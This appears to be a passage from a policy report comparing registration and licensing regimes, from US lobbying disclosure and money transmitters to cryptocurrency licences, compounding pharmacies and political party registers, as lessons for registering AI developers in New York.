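The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which requires federal lobbyists to register and report who pays them, replaced a law that had worked badly. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found more than 10,000 lobbyists who had failed to register, according to the journalist Lee Fang, cited in Truthout's *What Is Shadow Lobbying?* Of those who did register, 94 per cent had not filled in the forms completely.

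Under the 1995 Act, people must register only if they both make more than one contact with officials on behalf of a client and spend at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying. Sunlight Foundation's *What is shadow lobbying?* (2016) wrongly describes these tests as alternatives. In 2016, firms were also exempt if a client paid them less than $3,000 a quarter. Since 2007, people who knowingly break the Act have risked a civil fine of up to $200,000 and, if they do so corruptly, up to five years in prison.

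The time test is easy to get around. Suppose a consultant works 400 hours for a client in a quarter and spends 80 of them lobbying. That is 20 per cent, so she must register. If she also bills the client for 100 hours of general advice, the share falls to 16 per cent and she need not register, even though her lobbying hasn't changed. Developers can't avoid New York's limit of 10^26 operations this way, because doing more of something else doesn't reduce their count.

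The best-known example is Tom Daschle, a former Democratic leader in the Senate, who advised clients on policy for years before registering as a lobbyist in 2016.

To find out how common this was, the political scientist Timothy LaPira, working with Herschel Thomas, bought a commercial directory that he calls the lobbyists' phonebook. It had 31,967 entries for 2012. Students searched the internet for everything they could find about a random sample of 367 people. According to *Shadow Lobbyists*, a set of slides on the results, 285 of them worked to influence policy, and the rest were mostly election professionals. Of the 285:

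- 48 per cent were registered and reported lobbying that year
- 18 per cent had registered but reported none
- 34 per cent had not registered.

Scaled up to the whole directory, the sample suggests that about 11,800 people reported lobbying and about 13,000 did similar work without reporting any. LaPira estimates that clients spent $6.7 billion to influence the government, about twice the $3.3 billion they disclosed.

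According to ProMarket, LaPira and Thomas counted anyone in the private sector whose job was to influence public policy, whether or not the Act's definition covered them. Many of the unregistered were probably below the 20 per cent threshold, or could at least say so, so the study doesn't show that half of America's lobbyists break the law. It measures how much lobbying the register misses, and even a register that listed everyone the law requires could miss half. The estimate may be low, since people who want to stay out of sight have no reason to appear in a commercial directory.

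Another study, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Shadow Lobbyists Run Rampant in the Swamp*, found that large lobbying firms' revenue rose by 10 to 20 per cent when they hired people who might be lobbying without registering. That is a large increase for someone who spends less than a fifth of the week on lobbying. Still, an hour of a former senator's advice may be worth more than a week of a junior lobbyist's meetings, and firms may hire such people because business is already growing. The study also suggests that unregistered experts in large firms can stay within the law by advising registered colleagues on whom to call instead of making the calls themselves.

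The lobbying record is relevant to large AI developers because lobbyists are also few, well paid and well advised. Lawyers who can keep a client's lobbying below 20 per cent of working hours can also plan a company's accounts to stay below a $500 million threshold. Prison and a $200,000 fine deter only people who would be breaking the law, and much of the gap in lobbying registration consists of people who have arranged their work so that the law doesn't require them to register.

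### Money transmitters and their banks

Money services businesses cash cheques, change currency, sell money orders or send money abroad. They must register with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, renew every two years and keep a list of their agents, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Notice and Request for Comment on MSB Registration Form* (2026). The statute sets a civil penalty of $5,000 for each day a business breaks the rule, an amount since raised for inflation. Knowingly running an unregistered money transmitter is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

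The public version of the register shows each business's name, address, activities, states and number of branches "exactly as provided by the registrant", according to FinCEN's *Money Services Business (MSB) Registrant Search*. A customer can look up whether a business has filed, but can't assume that an official has checked the entry.

It is hard to say how many businesses are missing, because a shop that only sells another company's money orders as its agent does not have to register itself. Counting every shop with a money-order sign would therefore overstate the gap. But the gap has lasted. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2005) examined signs of unregistered businesses and the reasons for them. Ten years later, the same office's *FinCEN Continues to Face Challenges with Money Services Businesses* (2015) credited FinCEN with steps to improve compliance but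 still found problems with registration. FinCEN's *Enforcement Actions for Failure to Register as a Money Services Business* says that years of outreach increased the number of registered businesses, but that some still "flout the law".

The Internal Revenue Service inspects money services businesses, but the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Bank Secrecy Act Requirements* (2004) describes doubts that the agency had enough staff to monitor so many. Banks do much of the work instead. Under guidance that regulators issued in 2005, a bank should confirm that a money services business has registered before serving it, and should report any customer it discovers operating without registration.

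Banks are good at spotting unregistered money transmitters because they see their customers' deposits and transfers. If a grocer sells $40,000 of food a month but deposits $300,000 in cash and wires most of it abroad, he is probably sending money for his customers. The bank can notice this even if he has never called himself a money transmitter. According to a text on BankersOnline, officials have studied banks' suspicious activity reports to learn how, and how often, banks spot such customers.

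Businesses that do register can still lose their bank accounts under this system. A small money transmitter brings a bank little profit and some risk of a penalty, so the bank's simplest option is to close the account. Congress asked GAO, its auditor, to investigate after the World Bank and others reported that money transmitters were losing their accounts, and GAO points out that transmitters serve people who are less likely to use banks. FinCEN knew of the problem early. In *Statement of Don Carbaugh, Acting Associate Director, Regulatory Policy and Programs*, a FinCEN official names finding unregistered businesses and preserving access to banks as two of the agency's main concerns. The two can conflict, because a transmitter that has lost its account may carry on in cash or through a relative's account, where banks see less of its activity.

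A cloud company would not turn away a $140 million training run to avoid paperwork, and it might not look very hard for reasons to refuse the customer. Banks check their customers because regulators can punish them if they don't, and a law on cloud companies would need similar penalties.

### Experiments with informal firms

In many countries, most small businesses are unregistered. Governments have tried to change this by making registration cheaper and simpler. Economists have tested several methods by randomly assigning firms to them, so later differences in registration between the groups are probably due to the methods.

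*The Demand for, and Consequences of, Formalization among Informal Firms* (de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff, 2013) reports an experiment in Sri Lanka on getting firms to register with the tax authority. Explaining how to register and refunding the direct costs did not get more firms to register. But about a fifth of firms registered when offered between half a month's and one month's profit for the median firm, and about half did when offered two months' profit. The most common obstacle for the rest was a problem with the ownership of their land, which suggests that some firms could not have registered easily however much they were offered. Average profits were higher 15 to 31 months later, but a handful of fast-growing firms accounted for most of the increase.

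The experiment in Belo Horizonte compared help with enforcement. About 72 per cent of the city's businesses were informal, and their owners knew little about registering. Owners who gave an estimate thought registration cost 1,304 reais on average, but the fee for a sole trader was 236 reais (about $118). Their median estimate of the time it took was 30 days, but it took about a week. If ignorance had been the main obstacle to registering, giving owners information should have worked well.

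De Andrade and colleagues divided the businesses into groups:

- 331 received an 18-page brochure, an explanation in person and a telephone number for help.
- 328 received the same information, about $200 of fees waived and a free accountant for a year, worth about $1,800.
- 577 were due for a visit from a city inspector, who would give an unregistered owner 30 to 45 days to register and then fine the owner and close the business.
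- 593 were near businesses due for inspection, to test whether word would spread.
- A control group received nothing.

Neither the brochure nor the free accountant increased registration, and owners in both groups came to trust the government less. Owners may have learned more from the brochure than officials intended, because 42 per cent of those who read it said they had learned of extra costs. Registration cost a typical owner between 5 and 25 per cent of annual income in taxes and accountants' fees, so a $200 discount at the start made little difference.

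Inspections increased registration, but only among businesses that inspectors reached. Among all the businesses due for a visit, registration with the city rose by 3 percentage points. Many were shut, impossible to find or already registered. Among businesses inspected because of the experiment, the estimated increase was 21 to 27 points. These figures imply that the plan produced about one extra inspection for every eight businesses on the list.

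The neighbours did not register in greater numbers. Owners seldom talked to one another about such things and missed about half the inspections near them. De Andrade and colleagues also report that businesses the inspectors had closed had reopened by the follow-up survey. They calculate that more inspections would pay for themselves in taxes, but the city has less reason to fund them because it shares those taxes with the state and federal governments.

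*Can Enhancing the Benefits of Formalization Induce Informal Firms to Become Formal?* (Benhassine, McKenzie and colleagues, 2016) tested whether firms in Benin would register if registration brought more benefits. The government had just created a legal status for small businesses that was free and took one day to obtain. The sample was 3,596 informal businesses in Cotonou, the largest city, with average profits of about $79 a month. Advisers visited one group, explained the new status and helped with the forms. A second group could also get training and help opening a bank account, and a third could get all of this plus help in tax disputes.

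Over two years, 2.3 per cent of the control group registered. The visit alone raised the rate by 9.6 percentage points, the visit with training and banking by 13.0, and the full package by 16.3. Half of the control group later received leaflets and a short explanation, but no adviser tried to persuade them, and registration did not rise. The leaflets contained much the same facts as the adviser gave, so the adviser's persuasion and help with forms made the difference.

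The visits cost between $1,200 and $2,200 for each additional firm registered. The researchers later calculated, in *Does Inducing Informal Firms to Formalize Make Sense?* (Benhassine, McKenzie and colleagues, 2018), that this is more than the extra tax such a firm will pay in a decade. The firms that registered had less trouble from tax collectors and paid less tax at first because of an exemption, but their sales and profits did not clearly rise. When asked why they had stayed informal, about a third of owners in the control group saw no benefit in registering.

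| What officials did | Where | Effect on registration |
|---|---|---|
| Gave information | Sri Lanka, Brazil, Benin | None |
| Also paid the direct costs | Sri Lanka, Brazil | None |
| Sent an adviser to persuade and help, with free registration | Benin | Up 9.6 points |
| Added training and help with banking | Benin | Up 13.0 points |
| Added help in tax disputes | Benin | Up 16.3 points |
| Paid half a month's to one month's profit | Sri Lanka | About a fifth registered |
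| Paid two months' profit | Sri Lanka | About half registered |
| Put the firm on a list for inspection | Brazil | Up 3 points |
| Inspected the firm | Brazil | Up 21 to 27 points |

The figure for inspection in the last row is higher than any from Benin, but it isn't fairly comparable, because advisers in Benin completed a first visit to 98 per cent of the firms on their list and the Brazilian inspectors reached far fewer of theirs. A government choosing between the two methods should compare the 3 points for inspection with the 16.3 for Benin, unless it can get its inspectors to reach more firms. The countries and the type of registration also differed.

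Firms are far more willing to register when doing so brings no further obligations. Benhassine and colleagues cite an experiment in Malawi in which 75 per cent of the firms offered help by researchers obtained a business registration certificate, which did not involve tax. Help and free registration had no effect on whether firms there registered for tax. Firms stayed away mainly because of the taxes they would owe once officials knew about them, and only a little because of the paperwork.

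### Rich laboratories and informal developers

These experiments provide little direct evidence about a company like OpenAI. A hairdresser in Belo Horizonte might give up a tenth of her income to become formal, while a developer with $500 million in revenue that spends $4 million a year on fees and safety duties gives up 0.8 per cent of its revenue. The developer doesn't need a brochure because its lawyers already know the law, and no government would pay it two months' profit to register. Large developers are more like S&P Global, which registered as soon as it learned of its mistake, or the lobbying firms, which know exactly where the thresholds are.

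The Malawian result may still apply to AI developers, because a company that files in New York also acknowledges that the safety duties apply to it. If a trading firm with a secret model stays off the register, the paperwork is unlikely to be the reason. Regulators could test this by asking every company that rents large numbers of chips for a name and an address, with no other duty attached, and seeing which ones respond.

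Informal developers have more in common with the firms in the experiments. Lantern's volunteers have little money, would gain nothing from appearing on a register and might fear what came next. A government would probably learn little about such groups by publishing guidance or waiving a fee. It could offer them something useful in return for registering, such as free computing or legal advice, but the groups that accepted would tend to be the respectable ones. A group that strips the safeguards from open models would not give its members' names for a few hours of free computing. In Benin, the firms most likely to register already looked like formal firms, and even among the most promising kinds of business, most stayed informal.

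Officials also could not simply copy the Brazilian inspections. Surveyors in Belo Horizonte listed only businesses that operated from a fixed building, photographed each one and gave the inspectors its address. The inspectors still failed to find many of them.

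## What have licences done to unlicensed firms in other industries?

When an authority refuses a firm a licence, the firm can leave the jurisdiction (exit), keep working under a lighter permission that doesn't fit what it does (misclassification), or carry on in secret (concealment). After an exit, officials may know exactly who the firm is but have no power over it. After misclassification, they have a file that describes the wrong business. After concealment, they have either no file or one that ends with the refusal.

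These effects appear in New York's licence for cryptocurrency firms, Britain's register of such firms, a Massachusetts pharmacy that operated as a drug factory, and a private laboratory in Reedley, California. The table compares these cases using the same four questions as the earlier comparison of registers.

| Case | What the permission gave | Who else could check | How visible a firm without it was | What it risked |
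|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's cryptocurrency licence | The right to serve New Yorkers | Banks that held its accounts | Anyone in the state could try to open an account | An order to stop and civil penalties |
| Britain's cryptoasset register | The right to trade from Britain | Banks and payment firms | Visible to customers, on websites or in shops | A public warning, an order to stop, prison |
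| The Massachusetts pharmacy, unregistered as a manufacturer | The right to make drugs in bulk | Hospitals and clinics that bought from it | Its shipments were far too large for a pharmacy | Mostly warning letters |
| The Reedley laboratory | Little that it needed | Suppliers and its landlord | Hardly visible from the street | Little until somebody looked inside |

### New York's BitLicense

In June 2015 the New York Department of Financial Services, which now houses the state's AI office, finalised the BitLicense, a licence for businesses that hold, exchange or transfer virtual currency for customers. The regulation, in a copy from the law firm Davis Polk, counts anyone who does business in the state as a New York resident, so a firm could need a licence without an office there.

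Twenty-two firms had applied by the August deadline, not counting those that sought a banking charter instead, according to CoinDesk's *NYDFS Receives 22 Initial BitLicense Applications* (2015). The department had 25 applications when it granted the first licence, to the payments company Circle, on 22 September, according to Orrick's *NYDFS Approves Virtual Currency Firm’s Application* (2015). The second licence came almost nine months later, and by the end of 2017 the department had licensed only four firms. It licensed four more between mid-May and mid-July 2018. By June 2020 it had approved 25 entities, six of them trust companies, according to CoinDesk's *Mga Tatanggap ng BitLicense* (2020), the Filipino version of its list of licence holders.

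New York's Department of Financial Services let firms that already served New Yorkers and applied on time carry on while it considered their licence applications, but newcomers had to wait. Bittrex, an exchange in the first group, traded lawfully for more than three and a half years before the department judged it unfit. The department denied both its applications in April 2019, the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth noted, after finding weak controls against money laundering, among other faults. Some of its New York customers had still not withdrawn their money that October, when the department gave them more time, according to a CoinDesk timeline.

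Other firms left. Caffyn (2015) reported that ShapeShift, which let people swap one cryptocurrency for another, blocked New York customers, and that Circle had once threatened to do the same. FinTech Futures' *NYDFS* (2015) described several companies that stopped operating in the state because applying and complying would cost more than they would gain. In *New York approves first virtual currency licence*, Hamblin (2015) wrote that a flurry of firms moved to the Isle of Man while New York's Department of Financial Services was still writing the rules, before it had refused anyone.

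A large AI developer would find it much more expensive to leave New York. Suppose it earns $500 million a year, 8 per cent of it from customers there. If it blocked them, it would give up $40 million to avoid registration and safety duties that might cost $4 million. A licence could change this calculation, because if officials took ten months to review each new model, the developer would lose many of those sales anyway and might launch elsewhere first.

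Nobody has published a reliable count of the firms that kept serving New Yorkers without a licence. In 2018 the state Attorney General's office referred three exchanges to the department for possible breaches, including Binance and Kraken, which had said they did not allow trading from New York. In 2023 the office's investigators used a computer in New York to open an account with another exchange, KuCoin, and buy some cryptocurrency, a test that officials can't run on an AI developer that sells nothing.

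The unlicensed trade has continued, and more than ten years after the licence began, a prosecutor still thought the state needed stronger penalties. In January 2026 Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan District Attorney, helped announce a bill with criminal penalties for what he called a "shadow financial system", according to Crystal Intelligence, a company that sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency.

The department has also tried to make entry easier. In June 2020 it proposed a conditional licence for firms that work with an existing licence holder, as Seward & Kissel's *DFS Announces Cryptocurrency Initiatives and Potential BitLicense Reform* (2020) explains. Established firms could then choose which newcomers to help, and they might not help a serious rival. In *What’s in the Bitlicense’s 5-year update?*, Coin Center, which lobbies for cryptocurrency users and developers, recalls that it criticised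 the 2015 draft for offering start-ups no easier way in. The group still thought the department needed to change its definition of who must have a licence.

### Britain's cryptoasset register

Until 10 January 2020, anyone could open a cryptocurrency business in Britain without telling the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. From that date, new firms had to register with the FCA under the money-laundering rules before they could trade. The register worked as a licence because the FCA could refuse a firm whose managers or controls it thought inadequate. Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, noted that the FCA also demanded marketing plans, details of IT systems and three-year budgets, which are usually part of an application for full authorisation.

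The power to refuse applications pushed firms out of the British register, and New York's AI office lacks that power. The table combines figures from the FCA's *Information on registration applications under 5MLD for the use of cryptoassets* (2022) and its *Feedback on good and poor quality applications*.

| | By 10 May 2022 | By 1 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 273 | 367 |
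| Registered | 35 | 50 |
| Withdrawn by the firm | 139 | 244 |
| Rejected for missing or poor information | 21 | 44 |
| Refused | 4 | 13 |
| Not yet decided | 74 | 16 |

The FCA formally refused only 13 firms, but about 19 times as many withdrew their applications. Some expected a refusal, while others planned to reapply with better paperwork or found that the rules didn't cover them, so the withdrawals don't show how many firms were unfit. Cryptocurrency firms still fared much worse than others. DL News' *Why the FCA rejected almost 90% of crypto firms’ applications* reported that 87 per cent of their applications failed over money-laundering concerns in one year, compared with an average of 36 per cent across the financial industry.

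The FCA was also slow. It missed a January 2021 deadline for processing applications from existing firms, and gave those firms temporary registration so they could keep trading. By 24 May 2021 it had fully registered five businesses, according to a Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament. The National Audit Office's *Financial services regulation* (2023) attributes some of the delay to a shortage of staff who understood cryptocurrency. More recently the FCA has approved more firms, 13 in the year to April 2026, but it still took 295 days on average, according to City AM's *Cryptoasset approvals surge as FCA softens stance*. Applications fell from 27 to 22, which may mean that weak firms no longer apply or that good ones have gone elsewhere.

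Many firms that withdrew kept their British customers. The payments app Wirex planned to serve them from Croatia, and the trading firm B2C2 moved some of its trading to its American company, according to Bloomberg's *U.K. Faces Crypto Exodus as Firms Sound Off Before FCA Deadline* (2022). Blockchain.com, which had about 100 staff in London and millions of British customers, also left the temporary register, according to The Block's *Blockchain.com becomes latest firm to retreat from UK regulation application*. Firms could legally keep serving British customers because they had to register only if they carried on business in Britain, and selling from abroad did not necessarily count. Gemini's head in Britain, whose exchange had registered, complained that the system favoured firms that stayed offshore.

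Britain later extended its rules on financial promotions to overseas firms that advertise to its consumers. Similarly, an AI developer that moved its office to Croatia would still be subject to New York's law if it continued to sell access in the state.

Some crypto firms kept operating in Britain without registering. In June 2021 the FCA's head of enforcement, Mark Steward, said 111 were clearly doing business there and must be dealing with banks, payment companies or consumers (Shome, 2021, *FCA Warns against 111 Unregistered Crypto Companies*). The FCA publishes the names of businesses it suspects of operating without registration. It can also order a firm to stop, and disobeying is a crime, according to the FCA's *Two arrests connected to suspected illegal £1 billion cryptoasset business*. New York could publish a similar list of AI developers that appear to have missed the deadline,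 after giving them a chance to explain. Customers would then not have to guess why a developer was absent from the register.

Britain is replacing the register with a licence. From 25 October 2027, most firms will need full authorisation, and those already registered will have to apply again, according to the FCA's *Cryptoasset firms*.

### The pharmacy that worked as a factory

Compounding pharmacies mix medicines for patients when standard products don't suit them. At a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives (2018), a speaker recalled that these pharmacies had been important in a swine flu epidemic, when children needed a liquid antiviral drug. States license compounding pharmacies, while the FDA regulates drug manufacturers, which must register with it and follow its production rules.

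The New England Compounding Center (NECC) held a pharmacy licence in Massachusetts. In the summer and autumn of 2012 it shipped over 17,000 vials of a steroid injection from three contaminated lots, according to Vote Smart's *Hearing of the Health Subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee* (2013). The lots averaged more than 5,600 vials each, far more than a pharmacist would mix for individual patients. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Majority Memorandum* (2012) reports that more than 14,000 people had received a potentially contaminated injection before officials understood the danger. By the following spring 53 people had died, according to the chairman of a second hearing (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *A Continuing Investigation into the Fungal Meningitis Outbreak*), and almost 700 others had fallen ill.

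Both the FDA and the state pharmacy board had known of problems at NECC for years, according to Pharmaceutical Executive. But the state supervised NECC as a pharmacy, and the FDA claimed authority only when a pharmacy's work amounted to manufacturing, which nobody had clearly defined. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, legislators complained that the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, had been unable to define the difference between a manufacturer and a compounder. Because NECC didn't have to register as a manufacturer, it didn't have to give the FDA a list of its products.

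The FDA's legal position was weak too. Courts had struck down a 1997 law on compounding, and the agency had since sent dozens of warning letters based on non-binding guidance (Insurance Journal, 2012). Democratic staff in the House blamed this gap between state and federal law (Insurance Journal, *Meningitis Outbreak Spurs Calls to Boost Pharmacy Oversight*, 2012). House Republicans answered that the FDA had received complaints for years and should have closed the company (Pharmaceutical Processing World, *FDA Had Many Complaints on Massachusetts Pharmacy*, 2013). The Republicans have a point, because an agency that has received many complaints can at least inspect. But the gap gave state and federal regulators a reason to leave the decision to each other.

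State pharmacy boards could not fill the gap in oversight. When Democratic congressional staff surveyed officials in all 50 states, only five boards could estimate how many inspections of compounding pharmacies they had carried out, according to Nature World News (2013). Even a diligent board would have struggled to supervise a Massachusetts company that shipped across the country.

Inspectors entered the plant on 26 September 2012, after patients fell ill, and saw black particles in sealed vials. The company then surrendered its licence. Federal prosecutors later said that it had also used invented patient names to disguise bulk orders as prescriptions.

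In November 2013 Congress created a new category of drug compounder, the outsourcing facility, which registers voluntarily with the FDA and may make sterile drugs in bulk without a prescription for each patient. In return it accepts federal inspections and manufacturing standards. About 70 facilities had registered by early 2018, compared with thousands of pharmacies that compound drugs. Most of those pharmacies fill individual prescriptions and don't need to register, so the low number doesn't prove that others were breaking the law. But the FDA cannot use the list of facilities to find a pharmacy that has expanded beyond what its state licence allows without telling anyone. Hospitals can help by buying bulk drugs only from registered facilities.

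An AI developer could be misclassified in a similar way. It might describe a frontier training run as research, or keep using a university's exemption after its work had become commercial. Officials would know its name and address but not that it belonged on the register. To catch such cases, they need to ask firms for quantities as well as descriptions of their work. An annual return of vials shipped would have exposed NECC unless the company lied. A return of computing operations performed, which New York does not require, would expose a misclassified developer in the same way.

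### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a small city in California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty, and found people working in a laboratory inside. Officials later found about a thousand mice, and containers labelled with the names of pathogens such as HIV and the malaria parasite. The occupant, Prestige Biotech, had taken over the goods of a failed company in nearby Fresno that sold pregnancy and COVID-19 tests.

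Several rules could have revealed the laboratory earlier:

- The city requires businesses to hold a local licence.
- California regulates medical waste, which a laboratory with infected samples and mice will produce.
- The FDA's registration rules for medical devices also cover companies that make medical tests.
- Federal law requires anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents, to register and submit to inspection. Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium are on the list.

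All four depend largely on the company coming forward. The fourth is the strictest, but it may never have applied, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, said it had found no evidence of select agents. A House committee criticised the agency in November 2023 for not testing the samples, because a label may be wrong or missing. Many other federal biosafety rules are conditions of public research grants, so a privately funded laboratory can avoid them. New York's revenue test leaves a similar gap for developers funded by investors rather than revenue.

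The laboratory stayed hidden with little effort, because it had no sign on the door and its customers had no reason to visit. It was found by a city employee who had no responsibility for pathogens but had the power to investigate a suspicious building. Federal prosecutors later charged the man they said had run the laboratory, in October 2023, with selling misbranded tests and lying to the FDA.

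New York's AI office has no inspectors who visit buildings for other reasons. It could ask fire and electrical inspectors to report data centres whose purpose nobody can explain, though these would more often belong to an ordinary cloud company than to a secret developer. The office would also have to act on the reports. The House committee said local officials in Reedley had struggled to get federal agencies to respond.

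### An offence that is easy to prove

Britain's campaign against cash machines that sell cryptocurrency is a good example of why licensing is useful. GidiPlus applied to register with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in 2020, and the FCA refused in December 2021. The company's owner, Olumide Osunkoya, ran machines anyway, at 28 places over about the next ten weeks. He then moved up to 12 of them to a business he had set up under a false name, according to the FCA's *Olumide Osunkoya sentenced to 4 years for illegally operating crypto ATM network* (2025). He typically added 30 to 60 per cent to the price of each transaction and did not make the required checks for money laundering.

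Osunkoya pleaded guilty and in February 2025 received four years in prison, Britain's first sentence for running an unregistered cryptocurrency business. The sentence also covered offences involving forgery, false identity documents and criminal cash. For the registration offence, prosecutors needed evidence only that he operated the machines and was not registered, and did not have to trace criminal money through them.

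The FCA's *Information on cryptoasset exchange services in the UK* (2022) confirms that the FCA had registered no operator of crypto ATMs, so any machine that officials found in use was illegal. In 2023 the FCA visited 38 places and disrupted 30 machines. The number advertised on a website that maps them fell from more than 80 in 2022 to none in 2024. Unadvertised machines could still be running, but they would attract few customers. The National Audit Office notes, however, that enforcement against the machines began only in February 2023, three years after the rules took effect.

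Prosecutors would have a harder case against a developer that trained an AI model without a licence. They would not have to show that the model was dangerous, but they would have to prove that the training run had passed the threshold, and for that they would need records from the developer or its cloud company.

Licensing can also keep unfit people out of a trade. Osunkoya's later conduct suggests that the FCA was right to refuse his company. But this depends on how well the regulator checks applicants, and New York's record is mixed. Thomas DiNapoli, the state comptroller, found that the Department of Financial Services had relied on patchy, outdated and sometimes missing background information about cryptocurrency firms, according to CoinDesk (2024). Blockworks reported that two of the eight applicants his auditors examined had not completed the fingerprinting needed for background checks.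 Genesis Global Trading, which the department licensed in 2018, gave up its licence in 2024 and paid an $8 million penalty over weak controls.

If the same department gained the power to license AI developers, it would face harder judgements than whether an applicant had been fingerprinted. A poor check could do harm, because customers may trust a licensed company more than an unlicensed one.

### Why a nuclear plant is easier to notice

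People who want to license AI developers often cite nuclear power, where operators need official permission and very few try to do without it. Part of the reason is that a company in the United States could not build a large reactor unnoticed. A large reactor takes years to build and needs thousands of workers, a great deal of cooling and a connection to the grid. It also holds tens of tonnes of uranium fuel, which only a few suppliers can make and which governments track.

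Even so, some governments have tried to build reactors in secret. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the International Atomic Energy Agency later concluded had very likely been an undeclared reactor. Hiding it took the resources of a state, and foreign intelligence services still found it.

*Certified Safe* credits aircraft certification with a remarkable safety record: two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 until the paper appeared in 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. A collision over Washington in January 2025 then killed 67 people. Certification deserves some of the credit, but an uncertified airliner would also be easy to notice, because it would need a runway, passengers and permission from air traffic control.

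Training is the stage of frontier AI development most like running a reactor, because it needs a large site and a lot of electricity. But an inspector who finds uranium fuel knows roughly what it is for, whereas the chips in a data centre can do thousands of lawful jobs. A developer can also rent the chips for a few months and leave, which nobody can do with a reactor.

The comparison no longer holds after training. If Calder stores each of its model's trillion weights in two bytes, the model takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a paperback. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a thief or an employee could copy it in about four and a half hours, leaving the original in place. Running the copy takes far fewer chips than training did. A licensing authority could watch Calder's training site for years without learning that somebody was running a copy in another country.

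## What does the registration of political parties show?

People can found a political party without permission, just as they can run a copied model. A few friends can agree on a programme, recruit members and hold meetings without telling any official. But they can't print their own ballot papers, and most democracies use their control of the ballot to get parties to register.

A registered party usually gains the sole right to its name and a place on the ballot under that name. It may also get public money, or its donors may get tax relief. In return, it has to name its officers, file accounts and report its larger donations. In Britain, a party must name a leader, a treasurer and a nominating officer, who decides which candidates may use the party's name. It sends the Electoral Commission accounts every year and, since 2024, has had to report any donation to its headquarters above £11,180.

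The table compares five countries. The American row covers political committees, which raise and spend money to influence elections, because American parties get onto the ballot under each state's own laws.

| Country | What registration brings | What an unregistered group can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | A protected name and an emblem on the ballot | Campaign, and put up candidates as independents |
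| Canada | The party's name on the ballot, tax receipts for donors, some election expenses back | Campaign, and put up candidates with no party name |
| India | An election symbol and tax exemptions | Campaign, and put up candidates as independents |
| Russia in 2007 | The right to nominate candidates in federal and regional elections | Campaign as a public association, with candidates only in local elections |
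| United States | Very little, since committees register because the law compels them | Spend money on elections, as long as they are not its major purpose |

### Britain and the Literal Democrat

In June 1994 a retired headteacher called Richard Huggett stood for the European Parliament in Devon and East Plymouth as a "Literal Democrat". He did not campaign or publish a manifesto, but he won 10,203 votes, as The Independent reported at the time. The Liberal Democrat candidate, Adrian Sanders, lost to the Conservative by 700 votes. If 7 per cent of Huggett's voters had meant to vote for Sanders, he lost the seat because of their mistake.

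The Liberal Democrats went to the High Court and lost. The judges agreed that the label would mislead voters, according to The Independent's *Letter of the law backs Literal Democrat*. But electoral law identified candidates by their names and home addresses and did not mention parties. The returning officer, who runs the election in a constituency, therefore had no list of party names to check Huggett's papers against and no power to reject them, so the officer had done nothing wrong by accepting them.

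The UK Parliament's *Registration of Political Parties Act 1998* created such a list and put the registrar of companies in charge of it. The registrar had to refuse a name that voters were likely to confuse with one already registered. A candidate who wanted to use a registered party's name needed a certificate from its nominating officer, and returning officers could reject a nomination paper without one. The BBC's *A Literal Democrat* credits Huggett's tactics with bringing about the Act. Another reason was that in 1999 Britain was to hold elections in Scotland and Wales and for the European Parliament in which people voted for party lists, and officials needed to know which organisations could submit one.

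An unregistered group in Britain loses little except the right to put its name on the ballot. It can recruit, publish and demonstrate, and its supporters can stand as independents, though voters can't tell from the ballot paper that two candidates belong together. The Electoral Commission, which took over the register in 2001, may still learn of the group, because since 2023 groups that are not registered parties have had to notify it before spending more than £10,000 on campaigning in the year before a general election.

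### Canada's fifty candidates

Canada first put party names on its ballots in 1970. To register, a party had to run candidates in at least 50 districts, as a speaker recalled in a House of Commons debate on openparliament.ca (2003). A change in 1993 made the penalty for falling short much harsher. The Communist Party of Canada, founded in 1921, ran too few candidates in the 1993 election. By its own account, it was the first of the small parties to lose its money and assets as well as its name on the ballot.

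The party's leader, Miguel Figueroa, sued. A summary from the Supreme Court of Canada lists what was at stake for a small party: tax receipts for donors, a possible refund of some expenses, and the party's name beside its candidates' names. At the time, somebody who gave a party $200 got $150 back in tax only if the party was registered.

In June 2003 the court struck down the rule. Young (2010) explains in *Figueroa v. Canada (2003)* that all nine judges found that it violated the right to vote, though they split six to three on the reasons. The majority held that the right to vote includes a right to play a meaningful part in elections. Small parties help people do that even if they will never govern, because they raise ideas that larger parties ignore and give dissatisfied voters someone to support. The rule made it harder for small parties to raise money and left their voters with a less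 informative ballot.

The government argued that the rule saved public money, prevented abuse of tax credits and made stable majority governments more likely. The majority did not accept that counting candidates served these aims well enough to justify the harm. The other three judges paid more attention to geography. Only Ontario and Quebec had at least 50 seats, so a party could contest every seat in British Columbia and still fail to qualify.

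Parliament responded in May 2004 by letting a party register with a single candidate. *The Charter of Rights and Party Politics* (MacIvor, 2004) analyses this change. Because a group might now run one candidate just to offer its donors a tax credit, the same law contained what a summary published by the Government of Canada calls "anti-abuse measures". A party needed 250 voters to vouch for it, and taking part in elections had to be one of its fundamental purposes. The number of registered parties contesting an election rose only from eleven in 2000 to twelve in 2004, but had roughly doubled by 2015.

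### India's parties without candidates

In August 2025 India had 6 national parties, 67 state parties and 2,854 parties that were registered but "unrecognised", according to the Election Commission of India's *Cleaning up the Electoral System* (2025). A party earns recognition by doing well enough in elections, so more than 97 per cent of registered parties had either never earned it or had lost it.

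Many of them had not contested an election for years. They had little reason to leave the register, because registered parties get privileges such as a symbol and tax exemptions (Election Commission of India, *Cleaning up of the Electoral System Continues*, 2025). Tax relief can attract people with no interest in politics. Suppose a businessman who pays tax at 30 per cent gives a shell party 1 million rupees by bank transfer, deducts the gift from his taxable income and secretly gets 950,000 rupees back in cash. He saves 300,000 rupees in tax, and the organisers keep 50,000. In 2022 Indian tax officials searched the premises of several small parties on suspicion of similar schemes. Other inactive parties are probably projects that their founders gave up.

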